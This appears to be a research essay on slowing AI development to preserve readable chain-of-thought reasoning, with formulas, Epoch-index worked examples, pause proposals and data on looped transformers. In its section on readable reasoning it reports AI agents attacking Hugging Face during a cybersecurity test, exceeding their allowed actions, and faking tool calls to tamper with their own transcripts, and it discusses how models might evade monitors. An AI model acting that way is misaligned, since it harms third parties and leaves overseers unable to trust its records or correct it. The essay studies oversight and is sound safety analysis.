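The length of the window no longer depends on s, the speed of progress. Speed now affects only which models the researchers have to work with. If p rises with capability, faster progress therefore gives more output, but if p stays constant, speed makes no difference.

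Developers other than OpenAI are already making design choices of this kind. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a small looped transformer whose weights anyone can download, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Looping alone doesn't make a model's reasoning unreadable, but if another company released a highly capable model whose reasoning was unreadable, a slowdown at OpenAI alone would not have delayed that release.

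Whether a date is fixed depends on who slows down. To one company, its rivals' plans may look like a deadline. An agreement that slowed all the companies would push that deadline back, and the formula for a capability limit would then fit better.

### When a choice of design closes the window

A developer can also end the window by adopting an architecture that reasons at length without text. The formula is the same as for a fixed date, except that T now depends on the developer's decision. A rule against such architectures delays T directly, so general progress doesn't have to slow. A general slowdown that doesn't change the decision doesn't delay T, and it lowers output because researchers have weaker models in the meantime.

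The rule would probably slow progress somewhat, which is the monitorability tax again, but recent evidence suggests that readable models can still improve quickly. Epoch AI finds that its capability index has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, which a rule against opaque designs would still allow. Opaque designs might be faster still.

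### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

In late November 2026 the best score of any model was 173, a figure from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. The example starts there and assumes that a capability limit, if there is one, lies at 183. Nobody has measured such a limit, and the example uses a 10-point gap for convenience. The results don't depend on the starting score, so a start at 167 and a limit at 177 would give the same ones.

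Epoch AI estimates that AI has progressed by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 a year before that. Halving today's speed to 7.5 points a year would therefore return AI to roughly its 2023 pace.

Suppose also that research output per year doubles with every 10 points, so that

p(c) = 2^((c − c₀)/10).

One unit of output is then a year of research at today's rate. If the capability limit is 10 points away, the integral of p over those points is 10/ln 2 ≈ 14.43, and total output is this integral divided by the speed of capability growth. At 15 points a year, the window lasts 8 months and yields 14.43/15 = 0.96 units. Halving the speed to 7.5 points a year doubles the window to 16 months and the output to 1.92 units.

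If the window instead closes after exactly one year, the result reverses. The output is 14.43/s × (2^(s/10) − 1), which is 1.76 at the higher speed and 1.31 at the lower one.

Both limits could also apply, in which case the earlier one ends the window.

| Speed (ECI points a year) | Output if it closes at 183 | Output if it closes after a year | Output if the earlier limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
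| 15 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 7.5 | 1.92 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

With both limits in place, the best constant speed is 10 points a year, because capability then reaches 183 just as the year ends. Faster progress would close the window early, while slower progress would give researchers weaker models to work with and still not keep the window open past the year. In general, the best constant speed is the distance to the capability limit divided by the time to the deadline, (c* − c₀)/T. If progress is already slower than that, slowing it further reduces output.

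Going too slowly reduces output less here than going too fast. Even stopping progress for the year yields 1.00, slightly more than continuing at 15. This depends on the deadline being a year away. If the deadline were six months away, it would arrive before the capability limit at either speed, and halving the speed would lower output from 0.66 to 0.57. The two speeds produce the same output when the deadline is a little over nine months away.

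### How much the assumptions matter

The doubling of research output every 10 points is the least certain number in the example. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon that METR measures. The ability to do longer tasks could make AI models much more useful to safety researchers. But Epoch warns that other quantities need not rise in a straight line with the index, so the relationship between the index and the time horizon may not have lasted.

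If research output doubled every 5 points, the case for speed under a fixed deadline would be much stronger. One year would yield 3.37 units at 15 points a year and 1.76 at half that speed. With a capability limit alone, halving the speed would still double the output, from 1.44 to 2.89. With both limits, the best constant speed would still be 10 points a year, because a steeper p changes how much researchers gain at each capability level but not the speed at which the two limits coincide. If research output did not rise with capability at all, every speed up to 10 would produce the same output, so going faster would have no research benefit to weigh against other reasons for going slowly.

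The argument for speed therefore holds only if a deadline arrives before capability closes the window and stronger models make safety research substantially more productive. The argument for slowing depends only on capability closing the window first. The choice depends more on how soon each limit will arrive than on the exact shape of p.

The same scale applies to a restriction on opaque designs. If no capability limit applies and developers would otherwise adopt an opaque design in a year, a rule that delays this by six months raises output from 1.76 to 3.61, with progress at 15 points a year. Even if the rule slowed progress to 12 points a year, output would be 2.98. In this example, the rule increases research output unless it slows progress to about 3 points a year or less. But if the window closed when capability reached 183, regardless of architecture, the rule would add nothing unless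 it also slowed progress.

### When to slow down

A developer can change speed during the window. Researchers produce p(c) per year at capability level c, so a year's pause adds more research the later it comes, as long as the reasoning is still readable. In the example, if only a capability limit applies, a six-month pause now adds half a unit, while the same pause just below 183, where research is twice as productive, adds a full unit.

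This also changes the best plan when both limits apply. A developer could continue at 15 points a year for eight months, stop just short of 183, and spend the remaining four months on research at that level. Its output would be 0.96 + 0.67 = 1.63, compared with 1.44 at a steady 10 points a year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds a similar pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks when to launch an AI far more capable than any human, judging only by the interests of people alive today. Without such an AI, those people will die of ordinary causes, so delay harms them. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

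Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that in Bostrom's model, both very fast and very slow progress in safety research favour launching soon. With fast progress the risk drops quickly anyway, and with slow progress waiting achieves little, so only intermediate rates justify longer delays. The calculation here can't produce that result, because it counts research output but not the downsides of waiting. If it included them, doubling a very small research output might not justify an eight-month delay.

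The more immediate difficulty with a late pause is knowing when to stop. Suppose the window closes when capability reaches 180, but the developer plans to pause at 183. At 15 points a year, capability passes 180 in less than six months, and researchers have produced only 0.60 units by then. At a steady 10 points a year, they would have produced 0.90. A late pause works well if the developer is right about the limit, but steady slowing protects better against a mistake.

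A three-point error would be easy to make. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 159 to 165, and at 15 points a year, crossing that range takes nearly five months. Scores also change when Epoch adds data or changes its method, as it did in November 2026. GPT-5.2 scores 153 in Epoch's table of frontier models and 155 on its own page. A developer planning a late pause would do better to track direct measurements, such as how well monitors perform and how hard a problem the model can solve without writing anything.

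### More safety research helps at any speed

Hiring more safety researchers, or giving them more computing power, raises p at every level of capability. If this multiplies p by a factor k, it also multiplies Q by k, because k comes outside the integral in each formula. More effort therefore increases output whether the window closes at a certain capability level, on a certain date, or because of a design choice.

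When both limits apply, doubling p at today's speed raises output from 0.96 to 1.92. Slowing from 15 to 10 points a year without extra effort raises it to 1.44, and doing both raises it to 2.89. Doubling the budget would probably not double p, since new staff need training and the easiest projects come first. If it raised p by only 50%, output would rise as much as it would from slowing alone.

The two can even support each other. A developer that moves staff and computing power from capabilities work to safety research both raises p and lowers s. They would conflict if safety research sped up capabilities, for example by producing better ways to train models. But with a capability limit, doubling p still increases output unless it also doubles the speed of progress.

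A developer that is unsure what will close the window can still expand safety research, but it needs to estimate how near each limit is before changing the speed of development.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts a month with a strong model as extra research time and ignores any danger from having that model. A late pause may allow the most research but also hold development at its most dangerous point. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how to time pauses, instead sets a maximum acceptable hazard. It requires a pause to begin before development exceeds that limit, last long enough to protect the development that follows, and end before competitors catch up.

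During a pause in that study, the hazard after v months is

w(t) e^(−m(t)v),

where w(t) is the hazard when the pause begins, at time t, and m(t) is the rate at which research reduces it. The hazard is highest at the start, so the whole pause stays below the ceiling only if w(t) already does. A developer that runs ahead to the most productive level before stopping may fail this condition on the first day.

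The shortest sufficient pause, in months, is the reduction needed in a later hazard, measured as a natural logarithm, divided by the protection that each month of research still provides at that later stage. In an example with invented figures, halving the hazard requires a reduction of ln 2, or about 0.69. If each month of research provides 0.1 of protection and all of it lasts, the pause has to be about seven months long. If only half of that protection carries over to stronger AI models, the pause has to be about fourteen months long. Q counts all research equally, including results that no longer hold for the next generation of models.

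*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also gives a reason to keep safety effort high after a pause. In its example, a twelve-month pause does not keep risk under the ceiling if developers return to their usual share of safety work when development resumes, but it does if they put spare computing power into safety.

The example also leaves out rivals' reactions, which limit how long a single country or company can slow down. Epoch AI finds that the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or about 8 points on the index. If the leading developers halved their speed to 7.5 points a year and their rivals continued at 15, the rivals would close an 8-point gap in about thirteen months, before the example's sixteen-month window ended.

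Some research can't be hurried or divided into smaller pieces. An experiment that follows a model through a year of real use produces very little if the window closes after eight months, however many people work on it. If the window closes at a capability limit of 183, halving the speed would extend it to sixteen months and make the experiment possible, a larger benefit than the doubling in the formula. If the deadline is fixed at eight months, researchers couldn't finish the experiment even with extra speed or staff, and would need to choose shorter projects or find a way to move the deadline.

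## The case for slowing down

The case for slowing AI development to keep model reasoning readable for longer depends on four claims: readable reasoning is among the best safeguards available, nothing is ready to replace it, further scaling erodes it, and developers can use the extra time to make AI safer. There is good evidence that readable reasoning matters today. It is less certain that scaling itself is the main threat, and developers have little experience of using a slowdown well.

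### Why developers depend on readable reasoning

Developers train a model in a limited range of situations and can't reliably predict whether its good behaviour will carry over to the many others in which they use it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but went against the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how behaviour carries over to new situations and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that the ability to check alignment techniques by experiment is arguably more important than the techniques themselves.

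OpenAI has mainly checked its models by monitoring their chain of thought (CoT). In reinforcement learning, the company rewards results and tries to leave the reasoning alone, so training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its CoT. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the CoT of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise the CoT.

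The investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, evidence that developers would lose if models' reasoning became unreadable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the investigation, pointed out that the agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, partly by faking tool calls. He argued that if they had been able to plan at length without writing, they could have built an elaborate false account of what happened, with nothing in their reasoning to expose it. Developers can catch a lot of sabotage by watching a model's actions, but only if the record of those actions is genuine.

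Monitoring a model's internal activity is the main candidate to replace CoT monitoring, and developers already use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check the model's internals at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more compute and read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Internal monitoring therefore works here as a first filter, while the later stages still use the text.

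Researchers disagree about how soon interpretability could replace chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would be at least as good as CoT monitors. Greenblatt doubted this and pointed out that interpretability monitors could also overtake CoT monitors because the CoT had lost nearly all its value. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A developer that gave up readable reasoning today would be relying on interpretability results that nobody has yet produced.

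Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks the CoT was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, so coordinating the industry around it is bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that if a safeguard is useful now and has no replacement, the fact that it will eventually fail is no reason to break it early. Shavit's reply is enough to justify preserving readable reasoning. But given Achiam's objection, the extra time from a slowdown has to produce something that still works after the CoT stops being readable.

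### Whether scaling is the threat

Pachocki attributes the decline in monitorability partly to models becoming more capable and partly to how developers now train and use them, but he doesn't think the decline is inevitable. He hopes OpenAI can find ways to improve monitorability and train monitors that use both a model's chain of thought and its internals.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks GPT-6 Astra's monitorability fell too far for capability alone to explain it. If capability were the only cause, he wrote, chain-of-thought monitoring probably wouldn't last another year without active improvement, and might not last six months. Slowing down would help most in that case, which would also be the worst one for developers.

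A developer that doesn't know why its models have become less monitorable still has a reason to hold back its next large model until it finds out. The tests that would separate the possible causes take time. If the developer continues at full speed and capability turns out to be the cause, it can recover the lost monitorability only by going back to a weaker model.

AI progress is also accelerating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If greater capability makes model reasoning unreadable,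 this acceleration reduces the safety research that people can do before then, unless AI also makes safety researchers more productive.

### What developers could do with the time

The announcement of the 2025 position paper on monitorability gave three reasons for extending the readable period: to do more science on capable models, to practise safety techniques "at an easier difficulty", and to get more useful work out of models that might be misaligned.

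The second reason may be the most important. Developers can find out which training methods work while mistakes are still fairly easy to notice, before they have to trust those methods without being able to read the model's reasoning. Suppose a developer has a new method for training models to be honest. It can compare the model's chain of thought with what the model told the user, and find at least some of the cases in which the method failed. If the developer could see only the answers, a model that had learned to lie well could look the same as an honest one.

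Monitoring also lets a developer use a model without fully trusting it. For example, the model might write security software or run experiments while a monitor looks for signs that it plans to sabotage them. That could make a lot of its work safe enough to use, including work on the next generation of safeguards.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that even an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier calculation, he is claiming that p, the amount of useful research people can do in a year,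 has risen from near zero to high.

Amodei would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A comment in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* gives a more specific list, including much better interpretability, a well-funded group of independent auditors with plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies, and a major effort to automate alignment research. Money alone can't do much to speed up the training of auditors, for example, because they learn the job by doing it repeatedly.

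Pachocki writes that safety methods have often come out of general AI progress, and that CoT monitoring itself became possible only because of advances in reasoning models. A slowdown might therefore delay the next discovery of that kind. He also thinks there is a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. He still wants to steer research towards alignment and monitoring, and to coordinate a slowdown where confidence in them falls behind.

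### Evidence that could persuade governments

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a political reason for keeping models readable. He expects powerful AI to be misaligned if it arrives soon. He had expected the models' chains of thought to contain a lot of evidence of this, which would make AI companies and governments more likely to respond reasonably. The first report about Astra's architecture made him fear that this evidence would disappear. When Pachocki explained that the model's depth was still low, Larsen called it great news, but urged companies to go no further until they had much better tools.

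Mowshowitz adds that people without technical training can understand a chain of thought because it looks like notes. An interpretability researcher who reports a suspicious pattern in a model's internal numbers would find it harder to convince a legislator. If this is right, the readable period has a political value that more laboratory research can't replace.

The Hugging Face attack offers some support for slowing down. Investigators used the agents' reasoning to explain the attack, and Amodei says it was one of two things that convinced him to call for slower progress. But the attack was alarming in itself, so it is hard to know how much the readable reasoning contributed to his decision. Governments had a mixed response to the call. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's Global Times called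 it an attempt to protect American dominance. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House later promoted an accord advocating independent evaluators inside AI companies and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Larsen's argument also needs companies to share what they find. A model's confession does nothing for public debate if only its developer reads it.

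### Declining opaque designs

People who want to extend the readable period disagree about how much development to restrict. The narrowest proposal is for developers to reject architectures that reason at length without text and continue all other development.

Tomek Korbak and Daniel Kokotajlo both want AI companies to act together to keep model reasoning readable. After the reports about Astra, Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trains an unmonitorable model at frontier scale would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era". He said that day had not come, and he would like the companies to commit jointly to preventing it. Kokotajlo wants an industry standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications. In the earlier position paper, Korbak and colleagues suggested only that developers consider whether to proceed with a less monitorable architecture, and explain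 their decision in the system card if they release the model.

Developers would give up fairly little by jointly committing to readable designs, as long as those designs remain competitive. But if OpenAI is right that architecture didn't cause Astra's decline, such a commitment would not have prevented it.

### Stopping at a monitorability bar

A developer could instead agree to stop or turn back if monitorability fell below a set level. Korbak and colleagues mention a mild version, in which a developer uses an earlier copy of the model if it sees monitorability fall during training.

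A minimum standard for readability lets a developer act on a decline before anyone has settled its cause. It also gives the developer a reason to look for the simplest repair. The developer can correct an error in the training system and continue, but if the decline comes from capability itself, the standard limits capability.

OpenAI has made a loose promise of this kind. In the Astra system card, it said it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It didn't say where the limit lies, which test would measure it, or whether reaching it would stop training or only a release. The exception is also broad, because OpenAI would apparently decide for itself whether a new method was good enough.

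Whether a model passes could depend on which test is used. Astra, for example, compared much better with GPT-5.6 Sol on long chains of thought of equal length than at medium reasoning effort. A developer under pressure might also train its model until the score recovered, without making the reasoning more informative.

Researchers also don't know how well monitoring needs to work. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor's accuracy doesn't determine whether it prevents harm. A monitor with many false alarms may still be useful if the developer can easily ask the model for another response, while one that looks accurate may fail against a model that is trying to evade it. The standard a monitor should meet probably depends on what the developer allows the model to do.

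Pachocki wants broader safety bars that would become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. For each more capable system, developers would build a safety case, an organised argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. OpenAI used its monitoring of Astra's CoT as part of its evidence that Astra was aligned. If developers had to provide such evidence before scaling further, a less readable CoT would weaken their case and slow them down until they found other evidence to replace it.

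Competition makes it hard for one company to adopt such a rule alone. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers four ways to address this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, or be legally required to pause. In the remaining option, one auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. If that auditor tested for monitorability, every company would have a reason to care whether its rivals keep their models' reasoning readable.

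A bar could also cover total risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, with independent assessors judging whether companies exceed it, but warns that this would need more preparation than simpler rules. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, so even a limit that sounds strict could allow a lot of danger.

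### Pacing everyone

General pacing slows capability growth regardless of model architecture, and most of its supporters want companies to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player gains if all cooperate but loses by cooperating alone.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including Pachocki's and Amodei's, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down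 later, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, though the letter is sometimes taken as a call to slow down immediately.

Amodei went further in September. He cited both self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, and warned that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Neither of his two main reasons is the loss of readable reasoning, so his case for pacing would hold even if monitorability stopped falling. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that democratic countries coordinate standards and limits on progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

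Anthropic promised to take only the first of these steps, admitting evaluators, on its own. Infobae objected that this lets outsiders see what a company does but doesn't slow it down. The limits on progress would have required rivals to cooperate, probably with an exemption from competition law. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, though not necessarily for the same thing. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases might prevent misuse, but it would not lengthen the readable period inside a company that kept training more capable models.

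In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait, as The Straits Times reported. The wait doesn't apply to alignment, security or safety work, so in principle it slows capability growth without slowing safety research. Its effect is probably small, because the previous model can still help with capabilities research during those two weeks, and Anthropic gives up only the additional help the new one would have provided.

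A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit would keep models' reasoning readable only if it took effect before they could do most tasks without writing it out. Astra's progress suggests that models may reach that point well before they are far smarter than humans at everything.

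### A full pause

The broadest proposals would stop the most advanced AI development. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

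Mowshowitz makes his support for a pause depend partly on monitoring. After reading the Astra system card in September, he wrote that the industry should perhaps pace itself and should prepare for a pause, but that pausing would be premature. He would support a pause if models kept improving as they had with Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, alignment problems remained anywhere near as serious, and developers also lost effective monitoring. He thinks those three conditions together would clearly be enough, though other developments might justify a pause too. The third condition covers monitoring in general, so it might not be met at a company that couldn't read its models' chains of thought but had excellent monitors of their actions and internals.

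In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his December reply to Amodei, Mowshowitz argues that the United States leads China by enough to make that objection weaker than it sounds. He asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. He also points out that Amodei promises to stop if safe development proves impossible but doesn't explain how he would find out. Readable reasoning is one of the few ways he might learn that safe development is impossible.

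### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case below, and the company's later post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date of its largest run.

| What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of a model for long tasks | Until OpenAI had added new tests and monitoring | New kinds of failure |
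| OpenAI research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied; many Astra runs were still stopped on 18 August | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Need for more evidence of safety and alignment |
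| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

These cases show that leading companies can stop valuable work for weeks without waiting for a treaty, and that a company can use the time. During its delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. But the company already knew how to do much of this engineering, so it is weaker evidence that a pause can produce a new way to oversee models whose reasoning nobody can read.

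The pauses were short compared with what supporters of slowing want. In the earlier worked example, stopping all progress for six weeks now would add about 0.12 units of research to the 0.96 that people would otherwise produce, or roughly 12%. Anthropic's delay must have added less, because smaller experiments continued and other companies didn't stop.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, and it released new models in September and November. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

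Monitoring played a large part in these pauses, but the declining readability of CoT did not trigger any of them. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI began monitoring whole sequences of actions. In August, it extended monitoring to training runs and tests it had not covered before. Both changes addressed gaps in where and how OpenAI monitored its models. When its own tests then showed that monitors could learn substantially less from Astra's reasoning, OpenAI released the model anyway, and the limit it promised applies only to further decline from that level.

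## What slowing costs, and how it can backfire

A developer that holds back a less readable model may lose customers and its place among the leaders. Critics of slowing think that if readable models are less efficient, losses like these give companies a reason to abandon them. Even if companies agree to keep them, the agreement may not last, and the designs it held back could then arrive all at once.

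### Guesses about the monitorability tax

In 2025, OpenAI measured the monitorability tax as the extra computing power needed to run a smaller model for longer. The bigger worry is what developers would give up by refusing neuralese (reasoning that isn't in human language). Delaney, Guest and Araujo warn in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that reason this way might perform just as well at lower cost.

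The three researchers informally asked some of the more technical people in AI safety how much more efficient neuralese would be when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The median respondent's median guess was a tenfold gain. Delaney guessed that companies would probably switch to neuralese if the gain were more than about threefold, because they would not jointly agree to give up that much efficiency. If both guesses are right, an agreement to keep reasoning readable will eventually fail.

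Both are weak evidence. The respondents were a miscellaneous group, and their answers varied enormously. They work on safety, so they may know less about the efficiency of new architectures than the people who build them. People who worry about neuralese may also be more likely to expect it to work. Nobody had a large neuralese model to measure. Delaney says nobody will know the size of the tax until an opaque model outperforms the best models that write out their reasoning, and he put a question mark after his threefold limit.

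The survey also asked about conditions at the time of AGI. Neuralese may offer little today even if it is ten times as efficient by then, so companies could keep their models' reasoning readable until the advantage appears while giving up little.

### What developers gain by looping

There are no public results for a large neuralese model, but several groups have trained looped transformers, which are a small step in that direction. The number of parameters in a looped model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to how much computation it uses. Running one block of layers four times takes about as much computation as running four different blocks once each. A looped model should beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters because it uses several times more computation. To find out whether looping is efficient, researchers have to give both models the same amount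 of computation.

Huginn, a looped model built by Geiping and colleagues, ran an average of 32 loops in training. About 1.5 billion of its 3.5 billion parameters are inside the loop, so with 32 loops it does as much computation per token as an ordinary model with about 1.5 × 32 + 2 = 50 billion parameters. This comparison doesn't measure the quality of its answers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn did significantly better on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to rely on loops.

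In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They began training with eight loops but cut the number to four after training became unstable. The finished models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The smaller size saves memory, but four loops give the larger Ouro model roughly the computing load of a 10.4-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't show that looping saves computation. The ordinary models had also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

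Reinforcement learning did not significantly improve Ouro. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such small models had little left to gain after their earlier training. The standard software for generating text quickly also could not handle a variable number of loops. Developers could probably solve the software problem, but until they do, it puts models like Ouro at a disadvantage, since reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

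Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models to measure the value of a loop. They define a looped model's effective size as

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

where N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_rec the number inside it and r the number of loops. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new blocks. If φ were 0, repeating it would add nothing. They measured φ at 0.46. With four loops, a block is therefore worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 blocks, although the developer pays for the computation of four.

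Newer designs get more out of each loop. Three of the studies below use mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such models gained little from extra loops because their internal numbers grew with every loop until training became unstable, and because they kept choosing the same experts. When He and colleagues scaled down the change each loop makes and let each loop choose its own experts, small models trained stably with 9 to 12 loops.

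In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) studied how the gains at Meta depend on the number of loops and experts. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Loopie, which runs each layer twice before the next.

| Study | Looped model | Loops | Basis of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | 410 million parameters | 4 | Same training data | Equals an ordinary 580-million-parameter model, at the training cost of a 1-billion one |
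| He and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | Nearly the same computation | Average accuracy of 39.5%, against 38.8% without looping |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.3 billion, 0.3 billion active per token | 5 | Same training computation | Roughly equals a model twice its size on reasoning, but scores 46.9 against 50.2 overall |
| Gao and colleagues | 20 billion, 2 billion active per token | 2 | Same training time | Overtakes an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model late in training |

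In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped model, which is the less readable design, costs about 1.7 times as much to train as a model of the same quality without looping. Chen and colleagues' looped model kept up with a larger ordinary model on reasoning, but at four or five loops it needed 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computation to run.

Loopie has the best result, partly because its training uses hardware more efficiently. A model that stores fewer layers needs less memory during training, so each chip can process more text at once. Gao and colleagues used the time they saved to train a wider, slightly deeper model, which did about 1.4 times as much nominal computation as the ordinary model in the same time.

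The returns also shrink as the number of loops rises. Gao and colleagues stopped at two because they found the largest marginal benefit there. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) tested models with up to 12 loops and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth. Going from four loops to eight would then add as much accuracy as going from two to four, for twice as much extra computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop makes users wait longer and, in standard software, increases the memory a model needs while running.

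None of these gains comes close to threefold, so developers would currently lose little from a limit on deep looping. The results are much weaker evidence about neuralese, which would also carry vectors from one token to the next. The largest of these models is far smaller than a frontier model, and looping helps most on reasoning, which developers care about a great deal. The survey's guess of a tenfold tax for AGI could still be right.

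### Why companies might abandon readability anyway

Even a modest advantage can start a race. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between a readable and an opaque design. Each time a company chooses the opaque design, both companies lose 2 points because accidents become more likely. If only one company chooses it, that company also gains 3 points for taking the lead, and the other loses 3 more for falling behind. If both choose it, neither gets a lead. The last column shows what happens if taking the lead is worth only 1 point but a company that falls behind still loses 3.

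| A chooses | B chooses | A's result if a lead is worth 3 | A's result if a lead is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | 0 | 0 |
| Opaque | Readable | 1 | −1 |
| Readable | Opaque | −5 | −5 |
| Opaque | Opaque | −4 | −4 |

Suppose a lead is worth 3. If B stays readable, A gets 1 by going opaque and 0 by staying readable. If B goes opaque, A gets −4 by going opaque too and −5 by staying readable. So A does better by going opaque whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go opaque and get −4, when each would have gotten 0 if both had stayed readable.

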